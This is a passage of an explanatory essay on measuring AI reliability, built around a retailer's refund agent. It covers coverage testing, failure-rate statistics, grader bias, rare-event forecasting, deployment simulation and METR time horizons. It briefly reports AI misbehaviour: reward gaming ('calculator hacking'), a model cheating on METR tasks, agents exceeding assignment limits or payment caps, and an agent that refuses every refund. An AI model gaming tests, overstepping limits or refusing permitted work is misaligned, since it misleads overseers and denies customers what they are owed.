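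Aviation engineers face the same problem. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of AI systems to show that their tests cover the whole operational design domain. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots how to change their vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe each encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 levels gives 55,296,000 cells.

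The researchers first reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to a single level each, which left 192,000 cells. They then used the laws of motion to remove encounters that could not become dangerous. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a conflict means coming within 100 feet vertically. With t seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the difference in altitude is no more than

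> h_max(t) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × t) feet

Ten seconds before the closest approach, for example, any difference above 633 feet is safe. Removing those cells, along with encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, left 76,416 cells. The group's existing simulations, with 1.97 million recorded states, had reached 2,001 of them, or 2.6 percent. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The method mainly produces a list of the cells still to be tested.

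Most of the reduction came from fixing two variables, which removed 99.7 percent of the original cells. The two physical constraints then removed 60 percent of the remainder. Fixing the variables also narrowed the claim, because the other aircraft flew level in all of the scenarios considered. Full coverage of the remaining cells would therefore provide no evidence about scenarios in which that aircraft climbed or descended.

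The retailer could borrow part of this method, because its own rules make some combinations impossible. For example, an order that has not been shipped cannot have arrived damaged. But Stefani and colleagues exclude categorical variables with no natural order, and the reason for a refund is one of those. Two encounters in one VerticalCAS cell also differ by no more than 30 feet, 200 feet per minute and one second, whereas two conversations in the cell for damaged goods may have almost no words in common. Even in aviation, a single scenario is enough to mark a cell as covered, which the researchers say does not show that the system behaves correctly there.

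A weaker standard is to test every pair of levels from different variables. The ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125 combinations. One conversation tests 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen conversations could cover them all. These tests would find a fault that appears whenever a customer with earlier refunds reports a missing parcel, but they could miss one that also requires a particular payment method.

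The kind of rating proposed here limits an average failure rate. The retailer can estimate that rate from a random sample of conversations without testing every cell, however many there are. The sample needs the same mix of cases as real use. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, call this representativeness and distinguish it from completeness, which means covering the combinations. EASA asks for both but doesn't specify how to quantify either.

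For representativeness, they compare the expected distribution P of each variable with the distribution Q in the test data, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

> D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

D is zero when the two distributions match. The researchers suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values from 0.05 to 0.15 as good. They offer these thresholds as guidance, not regulatory limits.

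A test set can get a good score and still lead the retailer to underestimate the failure rate. Suppose 70 percent of the retailer's conversations concern unwanted goods, 20 percent damaged goods and 10 percent missing parcels, while the test set has 75, 23 and 2 percent. D is then about 0.085, which is a good score. If the agent fails only on missing parcels, in one of every hundred such conversations, the failure rate estimated from the test set will be 1 in 5,000, when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The retailer should therefore compare how often the cases most likely to fail occur in the test set and in real use, as well as checking the overall score.

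### Smaller domains

Another response to a large domain is to divide it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose "micro-ODDs", small operating domains that each have their own guard. A guard is a simpler system, built by conventional engineering, that steps in when the AI is about to do something dangerous. In heavy traffic, a car's guard might combine forward radar with emergency braking. A highway guard would do better to look further ahead with cameras and adjust the speed. A detector recognises which domain the car is in and selects the matching guard. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to produce fewer false alarms and gentler interventions than one guard for all conditions.

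The retailer could divide its domain by the reason for the refund. The guard could then run checks that don't need a language model. For a missing parcel, it would check the courier's record, and for unwanted goods, it would check that the warehouse had received the return before the deadline.

This approach then depends on the detector, which must itself be highly reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task in a car is fairly simple. In a chat, a detector that has to recognise the customer's reason from free text again faces the problem that topics have no clear boundaries. Letting the customer pick a reason from a menu would avoid most of this problem. Some customers will pick the wrong one, but the guard can still check their choice against the order record.

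### The domain people describe

All these divisions use categories that make sense to people. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a learned system responds to a different domain, made of patterns in arrays of numbers. In their example, an image-recognition program labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus. A written domain of roads, weather and traffic would not have led anyone to test for that. Designers also cannot assume that the conditions people find difficult, such as fog, are the ones that cause trouble for the software.

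Ryan and McDermid warn that making the human description more detailed may fill a few more gaps while creating false confidence. They would prefer to examine the trained system to find out where it actually works, then use the gaps they find to design monitors and other protections. They are unsure how feasible this is. The examination would also need repeating after retraining, which can change the domain to which the system responds.

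The retailer has the same problem. It sorts conversations by product and reason, but the agent's errors might depend on whether the order number comes before or after the complaint. None of the ten variables would reveal this. The retailer can partly address the problem by writing each test case in many different ways and checking whether the decision changes. If the order of the sentences matters, the retailer can add it as another variable to test, or remove the variation by asking for the order number on a form.

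### The refund agent's specification

The retailer can now write out E. Each conversation concerns one order, and a turn is one customer message and the agent's reply.

| Condition | Limit | How the retailer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| System | One version of the model, with fixed instructions and a fixed refund policy | Software compares version numbers |
| User | A customer logged in to the account that placed the order | The login system |
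| Input | English text only | A language detector, and no upload button |
| Length | At most 20 turns | A counter |
| Tools | Order lookup and refund payment | The agent has no access to any others |
| Spending | At most $200 in total on the order, including earlier refunds | The payment software |
| Human role | A staff member decides on any refund that would exceed the cap | The payment software requires a staff login |

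If a conversation goes outside these limits, the agent enters its minimal risk condition, in which it loses access to the refund tool and a staff member takes over. The spending limit applies to the whole order because a limit on each payment would let the agent send $150 twice for the same order.

The failure event F occurs when the agent issues a refund that the retailer's written policy forbids. An auditor uses the transcript and the order record to decide whether F occurred. If the policy accepts a customer's word that a vase arrived broken, paying a customer who lied is not a failure, even though the retailer loses money. Refunds that staff decide don't count as failures, but a refund above the cap that the agent manages to issue without approval does.

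The rating the retailer wants to claim is:

> For conversations within these limits, the agent issues a refund that policy forbids in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations, at 95 percent confidence.

This target is modest compared with one failure in a million demands, which Bloomfield and Rushby give as an example of what "rarely" might mean for a system that could do serious harm. Here a failed conversation costs the retailer at most $200, so if the agent meets its target, the expected loss over 100,000 conversations is at most $20,000.

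The unit also affects how strict the target is. If only one conversation in five ends with the agent paying a refund, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 conversations allows 1 in 200 refunds to be wrong. The retailer has to report both the rate per conversation and the rate per refund, or it could appear to improve the agent by sending it more customers who only have a question.

An agent that refused every refund would meet the target. Bensalem and colleagues note the same weakness in their architecture, which could certify a system that blocks all actions. The retailer therefore also needs to measure how often the agent refuses a refund that the policy allows.

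## Measuring how often the system fails inside its bounds

The simplest evidence for the refund agent's rating of at most 1 forbidden refund in 1,000 conversations, at 95 percent confidence, is a long series of test conversations with no forbidden refunds.

### Clean trials

Suppose the agent fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the result of another. The agent then gets through n conversations without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 1,000, a clean run of 100 conversations proves very little, because it happens 90 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent confidence, the run has to be so long that an agent at the claimed limit would complete it at most 5 percent of the time:

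> (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 this gives 2,995 conversations. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the upper 95 percent limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication cannot rule out a complication rate of 3 percent.

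The table applies the formula to a refund agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day, assuming an auditor needs five minutes to check each one.

| Claimed limit | Clean conversations needed | Expected failures at that limit | Audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 a day | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 a day | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 a day | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 1 every 100 days | 250,000 hours |

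At 1 in 1,000, the retailer should expect up to ten forbidden refunds a day. If the average is ten, a day without any would come about once in 60 years. Whether that rate is acceptable is a business decision, but it sounds much lower when stated as "1 in 1,000" than as "ten a day".

The formula applies only to a run with no failures. A test can allow for a few failures if the run is longer and the pass mark is fixed in advance. If the retailer changes the agent's instructions after a failure, it has a different system and has to start counting again.

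### The limits found in 1993

Aviation engineers faced the problem of how much failure-free testing they would need long before language models. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar failure rate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

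Fixing faults as they turn up is too slow to meet the aviation requirement. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which successive repairs cut one program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last fault to repair would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. Their answer for the chance that it runs for a further time t is

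> R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of working for another 1,000. Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore takes a billion hours of testing. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting with a strong belief in the system, and that belief needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such evidence, including a good development process, formal proof and backup programs, and found that each adds some confidence but far less than a billion-hour claim requires.

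They also explained why software engineers cannot use a shortcut that works for hardware. If a part survives a test under more load than it will ever carry, a mechanical engineer can infer that it will survive a normal load. This inference depends on a stress factor, a quantity that makes failure steadily more likely as it rises. Software usually has no such factor, because it fails on particular combinations of events that nobody foresaw.

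Butler and Finelli noted an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing to meet their requirement, but one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. The refund agent is closer to the second kind. If a simulated conversation takes two minutes and the retailer runs 1,000 at once, it can finish 3 million in about four days.

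Computing time is no longer the main obstacle to extensive testing. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and that doubts about the test setup and about how outputs are judged correct had become more important. They also rejected the idea, often attributed to them, that no test can support a claim of a failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence somebody is willing to pay for.

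### Errors in the grading

Nobody will pay auditors for 250,000 hours of reading, so developers usually have another language model grade the outputs. Two numbers describe such a grader. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves alone. If r is the true failure rate, the grader will flag a share q of all outputs:

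> q = r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses this formula to show that a grader's raw count is generally a biased estimate. The bias can be large when failures are rare. For example, if 10 of 10,000 refund conversations contain a forbidden refund, a grader with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity would flag 9 of the 10 failures and about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable conversations. The retailer would measure a failure rate of 1.1 percent, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1 percent.

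Solving the equation for r gives a correction:

> r = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this estimate with a confidence interval, and measuring Se and Sp on outputs whose correct labels are known. The correction works well when failures are common, but at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a small error in the measured specificity changes the result a lot. If the retailer measures the specificity as 98.9 percent when it is really 99, the corrected failure rate comes out below zero. If it measures 99.1 percent, the corrected rate is double the true one. Measuring the specificity with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 40,000 correctly labelled conversations, many more than the 2,995 that an auditor could have read instead.

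A better use of the grader is as a filter. It reads everything, and a person checks only what it flags, which is about 110 conversations in 10,000. False alarms then cost some staff time but don't affect the estimate. Missed failures still do, and with 90 percent sensitivity the retailer needs 3,328 clean conversations instead of 2,995. It also has to show that the sensitivity really is 90 percent, which it can do by planting forbidden refunds in the test. If the grader catches all of the first 29, that supports 90 percent sensitivity at 95 percent confidence, provided the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones. (The two 5 percent risks add up, so the combined claim holds at only 90 percent confidence unless the retailer makes both tests stricter.)

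The planted cases matter because a grader may fail on the same cases as the agent. Littlewood and Strigini described this effect in separately written programs. An input that makes one program fail is probably hard, and so more likely than average to make the other fail. If an agent misreads a clause in the refund policy, its grader may well misread it too.

Ordinary software can remove part of the problem. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, counts the violations that software can verify and uses a model to judge only the remaining cases. The model flags too much, so the main results include both the software's count, as a lower bound, and the higher total with the model's flags added. The retailer could do the same, using code to check a refund's amount and date and a model to judge whether the customer's story fits the policy.

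### The same prompt many times

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and an unsafe answer on another. Most safety benchmarks run each prompt only once or a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) proposes running each prompt many times under stress, much as electronics engineers run accelerated tests using heat, voltage and vibration. The main stress is sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At zero, the model nearly always takes the most likely word.

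Broadwater took 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, covering 18 kinds of risk, and gave them to four models. The shallow test ran each prompt three times at temperature zero. The deep test ran each prompt 100 times at zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Two of the models looked almost the same in the shallow test and quite different in the deep one at temperature zero:

| Model | Shallow safety score (maximum 1) | Deep failure rate | Deep rate, harmful outputs only |
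|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.989 | 7.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3N E4B | 0.978 | 19.5% | 5.4% |

Broadwater's numbers don't quite support the conclusion that shallow testing can hide large differences in reliability. Three samples per prompt estimate the same average as 100, only with more noise. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since the shallow test gives half marks to an answer that neither refuses nor does clear harm, while the deep test counts it as a failure. Scoring Gemma's deep results by the shallow rules would give 0.876, which is still too far below 0.978 to be sampling noise, so something other than depth must have differed. A shorter paper by Broadwater, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports an average failure rate of 14.4 percent across the four models even with only three samples per prompt.

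Sampling each prompt more times does help find prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 2 percent of the time will show no failures in three samples 94 percent of the time, but in 100 samples only 13 percent of the time. Broadwater found that estimates settled after 20 to 50 samples per prompt. At the experiment's prices, 50 samples for each of 225 prompts would cost about 95 cents per model, including grading.

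The grading is a weak point. GPT-4o mini labelled all 72,620 outputs, and Broadwater checked 100 of them by hand. Even if all 100 labels were right, the error rate could be as high as 3 percent by the rule of three, which is more than GPT-OSS's rate of harmful output. The comparison between the models also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS if incoherent text counts, and 11 times as often if it doesn't.

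Temperature was a poor stress factor. In a preliminary experiment with Gemma on other prompts, the failure rate rose from 5.5 percent at temperature zero to 7.6 percent at 1.0. In the main experiment it stayed roughly flat for three of the models, and for GPT-OSS it fell from about 8 percent at zero to about 3 percent at 0.8. Most of GPT-OSS's failures at zero were incoherent text, possibly because models tend to get stuck in repetition at that setting. (The shorter paper says that failures increase with temperature and doesn't mention this exception.) An engineer can overheat an electronic component to estimate how soon it would fail in normal use, because heat reliably brings failure closer. A model that fails less under stress gives no basis for that kind of estimate, as Littlewood and Strigini would have expected.

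Repeated sampling also makes the independence assumption in the clean-trial formula less plausible. Broadwater acknowledges that outputs may be correlated, for example because the same service runs the model each time, but the bigger problem is that 100 answers to one prompt reveal little about how the model handles any other prompt. Suppose that 1 percent of prompts always make a model fail and the rest never do. A test of 90 prompts has a 40 percent chance of including none of the bad ones. With 100 answers per prompt, that test would produce 9,000 clean outputs, and applying the rule of three to 9,000 trials would put the failure rate below 1 in 3,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100. The safe calculation counts the 90 prompts as the trials, which gives an upper limit of about 1 in 30.

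Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a formula for the effective number of trials when n outputs come in groups of m:

> n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same group. If ρ is 0.2, 9,000 outputs in groups of 100 give about as much information as 430 independent trials. *ScopeBench* allows for this by resampling whole tasks, rather than single runs, when it computes confidence intervals. The retailer would therefore learn far more from 2,995 different conversations than from 30 scripts run 100 times each.

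### Failures too rare to see

Some failures are so serious that even one in a billion queries matters, and no affordable test will show one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict them from queries that have not yet caused any. The work, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, depends on the fact that a query which produces a safe answer may still have had a small chance of producing an unsafe one. They call that chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

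1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the worst query among n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-10⁶ chance of producing the bad output, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10⁴ chance. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries, or a 1 in 460 chance, and about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000,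 or 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others was to produce a bad output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. In most of these tests, the bad output was one specific sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, they counted any answer that contained a key word, and the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

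These experiments drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and the researchers say they did not study what happens when the two differ. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, say the forecast requires that the line stay straight far beyond the data and that the test set include the kinds of query that turn out worst. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, a line fitted to 250 prompts was off by 1.8 orders of magnitude on a set only eight times as large.

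A forecast that tends to be too low is dangerous in a safety rating. Schwarzer and Niekum address this by retraining the model until its worst cases follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The improvement was much smaller on the toxic prompts, typically a factor of about three for the small model they examined most closely. The idea is unusual but has a good engineering precedent, since chip designers also change a product to make it easier to test. The method is available only to someone who can retrain the model.

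Another approach is to make failures more common in the test and correct for it afterwards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model, samples answers from it, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, this yields estimates of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query, where direct sampling would usually find no failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model. It repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that existing estimators remain fragile for the rarest events. Some give consistently biased figures, and others return zero,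 which could make an unsafe system look safe.

### How long until the first unsafe answer

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) computes a lower bound on how many answers a model will give to a prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. The method is designed so that the bound holds for 90 percent of new prompts. If each answer to a prompt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe answer is on average the 1,000th, but the 90 percent bound is only 106.

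Most prompts produce no unsafe answer before the testing budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while most of the patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their statistical methods. They first train a model to predict the waiting time for an unsafe answer from the text of the prompt. They then adjust its predictions on a separate set of prompts until the bounds are wrong no more often than a target rate. This second step is a conformal method, which uses labelled cases to set a threshold with a known error rate on new cases of the same kind. The guarantee holds, with a small allowance for the size of the calibration set, even if the first model predicts badly, though the bounds are then less useful.

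They tested it by having Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, complete 99,442 half-sentences from a dataset of toxic and harmless text. The experiment took about 30 million responses, and the bounds held for close to 90 percent of the test prompts. They used an automatic toxicity classifier to identify unsafe responses and treated its labels as correct.

The method is unusual in letting repeated answers depend on each other in any way, as they do when someone keeps rewording a request. But it still assumes the prompts are independent draws from one unchanging source. The 90 percent is also an average over all prompts, so the bounds could fail for most prompts on one sensitive topic and hold nearly everywhere else.

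A 10 percent miss rate is far too high for the retailer's rating, but the question is still worth asking in its case. Its specification limits how long a conversation can be but not how many conversations a customer can have about one order. A customer who makes the same request in 100 separate chats, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a forbidden refund, has about a 10 percent chance of getting one. The retailer should add a limit on repeat conversations to E.

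### Replaying real conversations

All of these methods need test cases that resemble real use, and the most direct source is past use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations from an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader counts them in real traffic so OpenAI can compare the forecast with the outcome.

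Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate measured later. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose rates did change. The same grader produced both the forecast and the measured rates, so a good match doesn't show that either is the true rate.

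The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This matters especially for the refund agent, which fails by using a tool. The retailer can draw 3,000 past refund requests from its records, one per customer, but it can't replay them. Once the agent asks a question that the original staff member didn't ask, the record contains no answer, so a person or another model has to play the customer. The order database and payment system also need realistic copies. If these substitutes make the estimated failure rate five times too low, an agent that fails 1 in 1,000 test conversations may fail 1 in 200 real ones, and the retailer will find out only by auditing a random sample of live conversations.

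## Derating: running the model below its measured limit

If the refund agent issues too many forbidden refunds in testing, or the retailer doubts that its tests were realistic, the retailer can derate the agent by keeping the same model and giving it less to do. Derating works in electronics because a lighter load makes a part less likely to fail, but it may not make a language model less likely to fail.

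### The power curve and the fixed ratio

The power a transistor may dissipate depends on how hot its case already is:

> P = (T_junction − T_case) / R

Here T_junction is the junction's maximum temperature and R is the thermal resistance, in degrees per watt. For the invented transistor from the first section (150 °C and 1.25 °C per watt), the limit falls from 100 W with the case at 25 °C to (150 − 100) / 1.25 = 40 W at 100 °C. A plot of the limit against case temperature is a falling line called the derating curve. The US military transistor specification *MIL-PRF-19500/510J* includes several such lines and warns designers not to use the top one, which marks where thermal runaway begins.

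Running the part at 40 W on a 100 °C case follows the curve but leaves no margin. Space agencies add margin with fixed ratios. NASA's *EEE Parts Derating* limits semiconductors to 50 percent of their rated power, 75 percent of their rated voltage and a junction temperature of 110 °C. The invented transistor would then be limited to 50 W. On a 100 °C case, its junction could be only 10 degrees hotter than the case, which allows 8 W, a fifth of what the curve permits. The US Navy's NAVSEA also varies its limits by environment, with separate categories for protected, normal and severe conditions.

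ECSS's *Derating* (2011), a European space standard, explains why derating works. The strength of a part varies between manufacturers and production lots, and the stress on it varies too. A part fails when the stress exceeds its strength. If both are drawn as bell curves, their overlap indicates how likely failure is. Reducing the load shrinks the overlap by moving the stress curve away from the strength curve. The standard also warns against derating too far, because oversized parts add cost, volume and weight.

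### What counts as load

A model has no junction to overheat, but a company can reduce several things that resemble a load:

- the length of the task, measured by how long it would take a person
- the number of steps the agent takes before someone checks its work
- the length of the conversation, in turns or in words
- the tools the agent may use
- the size of the largest action that nobody can undo

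Shorter tasks and conversations may make failures rarer. Lowering the maximum payment mainly reduces how much money each failure loses. Removing a tool prevents every failure that requires it, but also all the useful work the agent did with it.

Researchers have studied task length most closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each one. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts success half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out, the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run on its own.

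### The half-life calculation

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50 percent horizon h is its half-life:

> S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Such a curve would arise if a long task consisted of many small ones and the agent had to succeed at all of them. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

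Solving the equation for t gives the longest task that an agent can complete at a required success rate p:

> t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 10-hour half-life, the results are:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

NASA's ratio of 50 percent would achieve little here. The agent would still fail 29 percent of the time on 5-hour tasks, which are half as long as its horizon. A 99 percent success rate requires tasks about 70 times shorter than the horizon, and each additional nine of reliability requires tasks another ten times shorter.

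### The measured horizons

METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which can be used to check Ord's model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The third column below shows the 80 percent horizon calculated from the 50 percent horizon with the half-life formula.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by half-life | 80% horizon reported by METR |
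|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

All six models do worse on shorter tasks than the half-life predicts. The uncertainty is large (the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours), and for four of the models the predicted figure lies within the interval around METR's estimate. But the prediction errs in the same direction for all six, and METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent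 ones, compared with the factor of about three that the half-life predicts.

Newer models can do longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that after METR's November update, the longest tasks were about a human working week, for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The measured horizons depend on how METR scores the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and according to Metavert its 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

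Derating a system to 99 percent reliability means relying on the far end of the curve, where there is very little data. METR (2026) gives the formula for its own fitted curve:

> t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. The two horizons reported for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. The formula then gives a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds, compared with 10 minutes under the half-life model. A third curve, the Weibull, which engineers use for parts whose failure rate changes with age, gives about 7 seconds when drawn through the same two points. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

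Ord has since withdrawn the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts an analysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that every model's failure rate fell as a task went on. The Weibull curve gave a 99 percent horizon one twentieth as long as METR's type of curve did, though both fitted the data about equally well. Ord concludes that horizons at 99 percent are "deeply uncertain".

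### A falling rate or a mixture of tasks

The title of Ord's second essay may still be too strong. A curve of this shape can appear even if the failure rate never falls during any task, as long as some tasks are harder than others.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half the tasks in a test and 2 hours on the other half. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes are of the easier kind, so the combined success curve flattens out. It crosses 50 percent at 8.3 hours and 80 percent at 1.4 hours, about a sixth as long, which is much like the gap in the real models. Yet within each task, the agent's chance of failing in the next minute stays constant. A customer with only the harder kind of task would get 80 percent success only on tasks of up to 39 minutes.

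*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a more general result. When β is below 1, a curve of METR's type is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Testing more tasks with one run each could not show which of these is true. Repeated runs of the same task help, because if tasks differ in difficulty, two runs of one task will tend to succeed or fail together. METR's results fit this pattern. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

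This difference affects whether derating helps. If failures accumulate over time, stopping the agent earlier prevents some of them. If the agent can't do a certain kind of task at all, it may fail shorter tasks of that kind just as reliably. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a third interpretation, in which a task's length works like an opponent's chess rating. A longer task is then harder as a whole, rather than giving the agent more chances to make a mistake. Splitting it up would help only if each piece were easier than the whole.

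### Whether less load means fewer failures

There is good evidence that models are less reliable with long inputs and conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

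Laban and colleagues had measured a similar loss in ordinary performance that year, in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or spread over several turns, and scores were an average of 39 percent lower over several turns. Much of the loss appeared with only two turns. If that also holds for newer models, most of the loss would remain after cutting a conversation from 20 turns to 10, and the retailer would do better to collect the details on a form before the chat begins.

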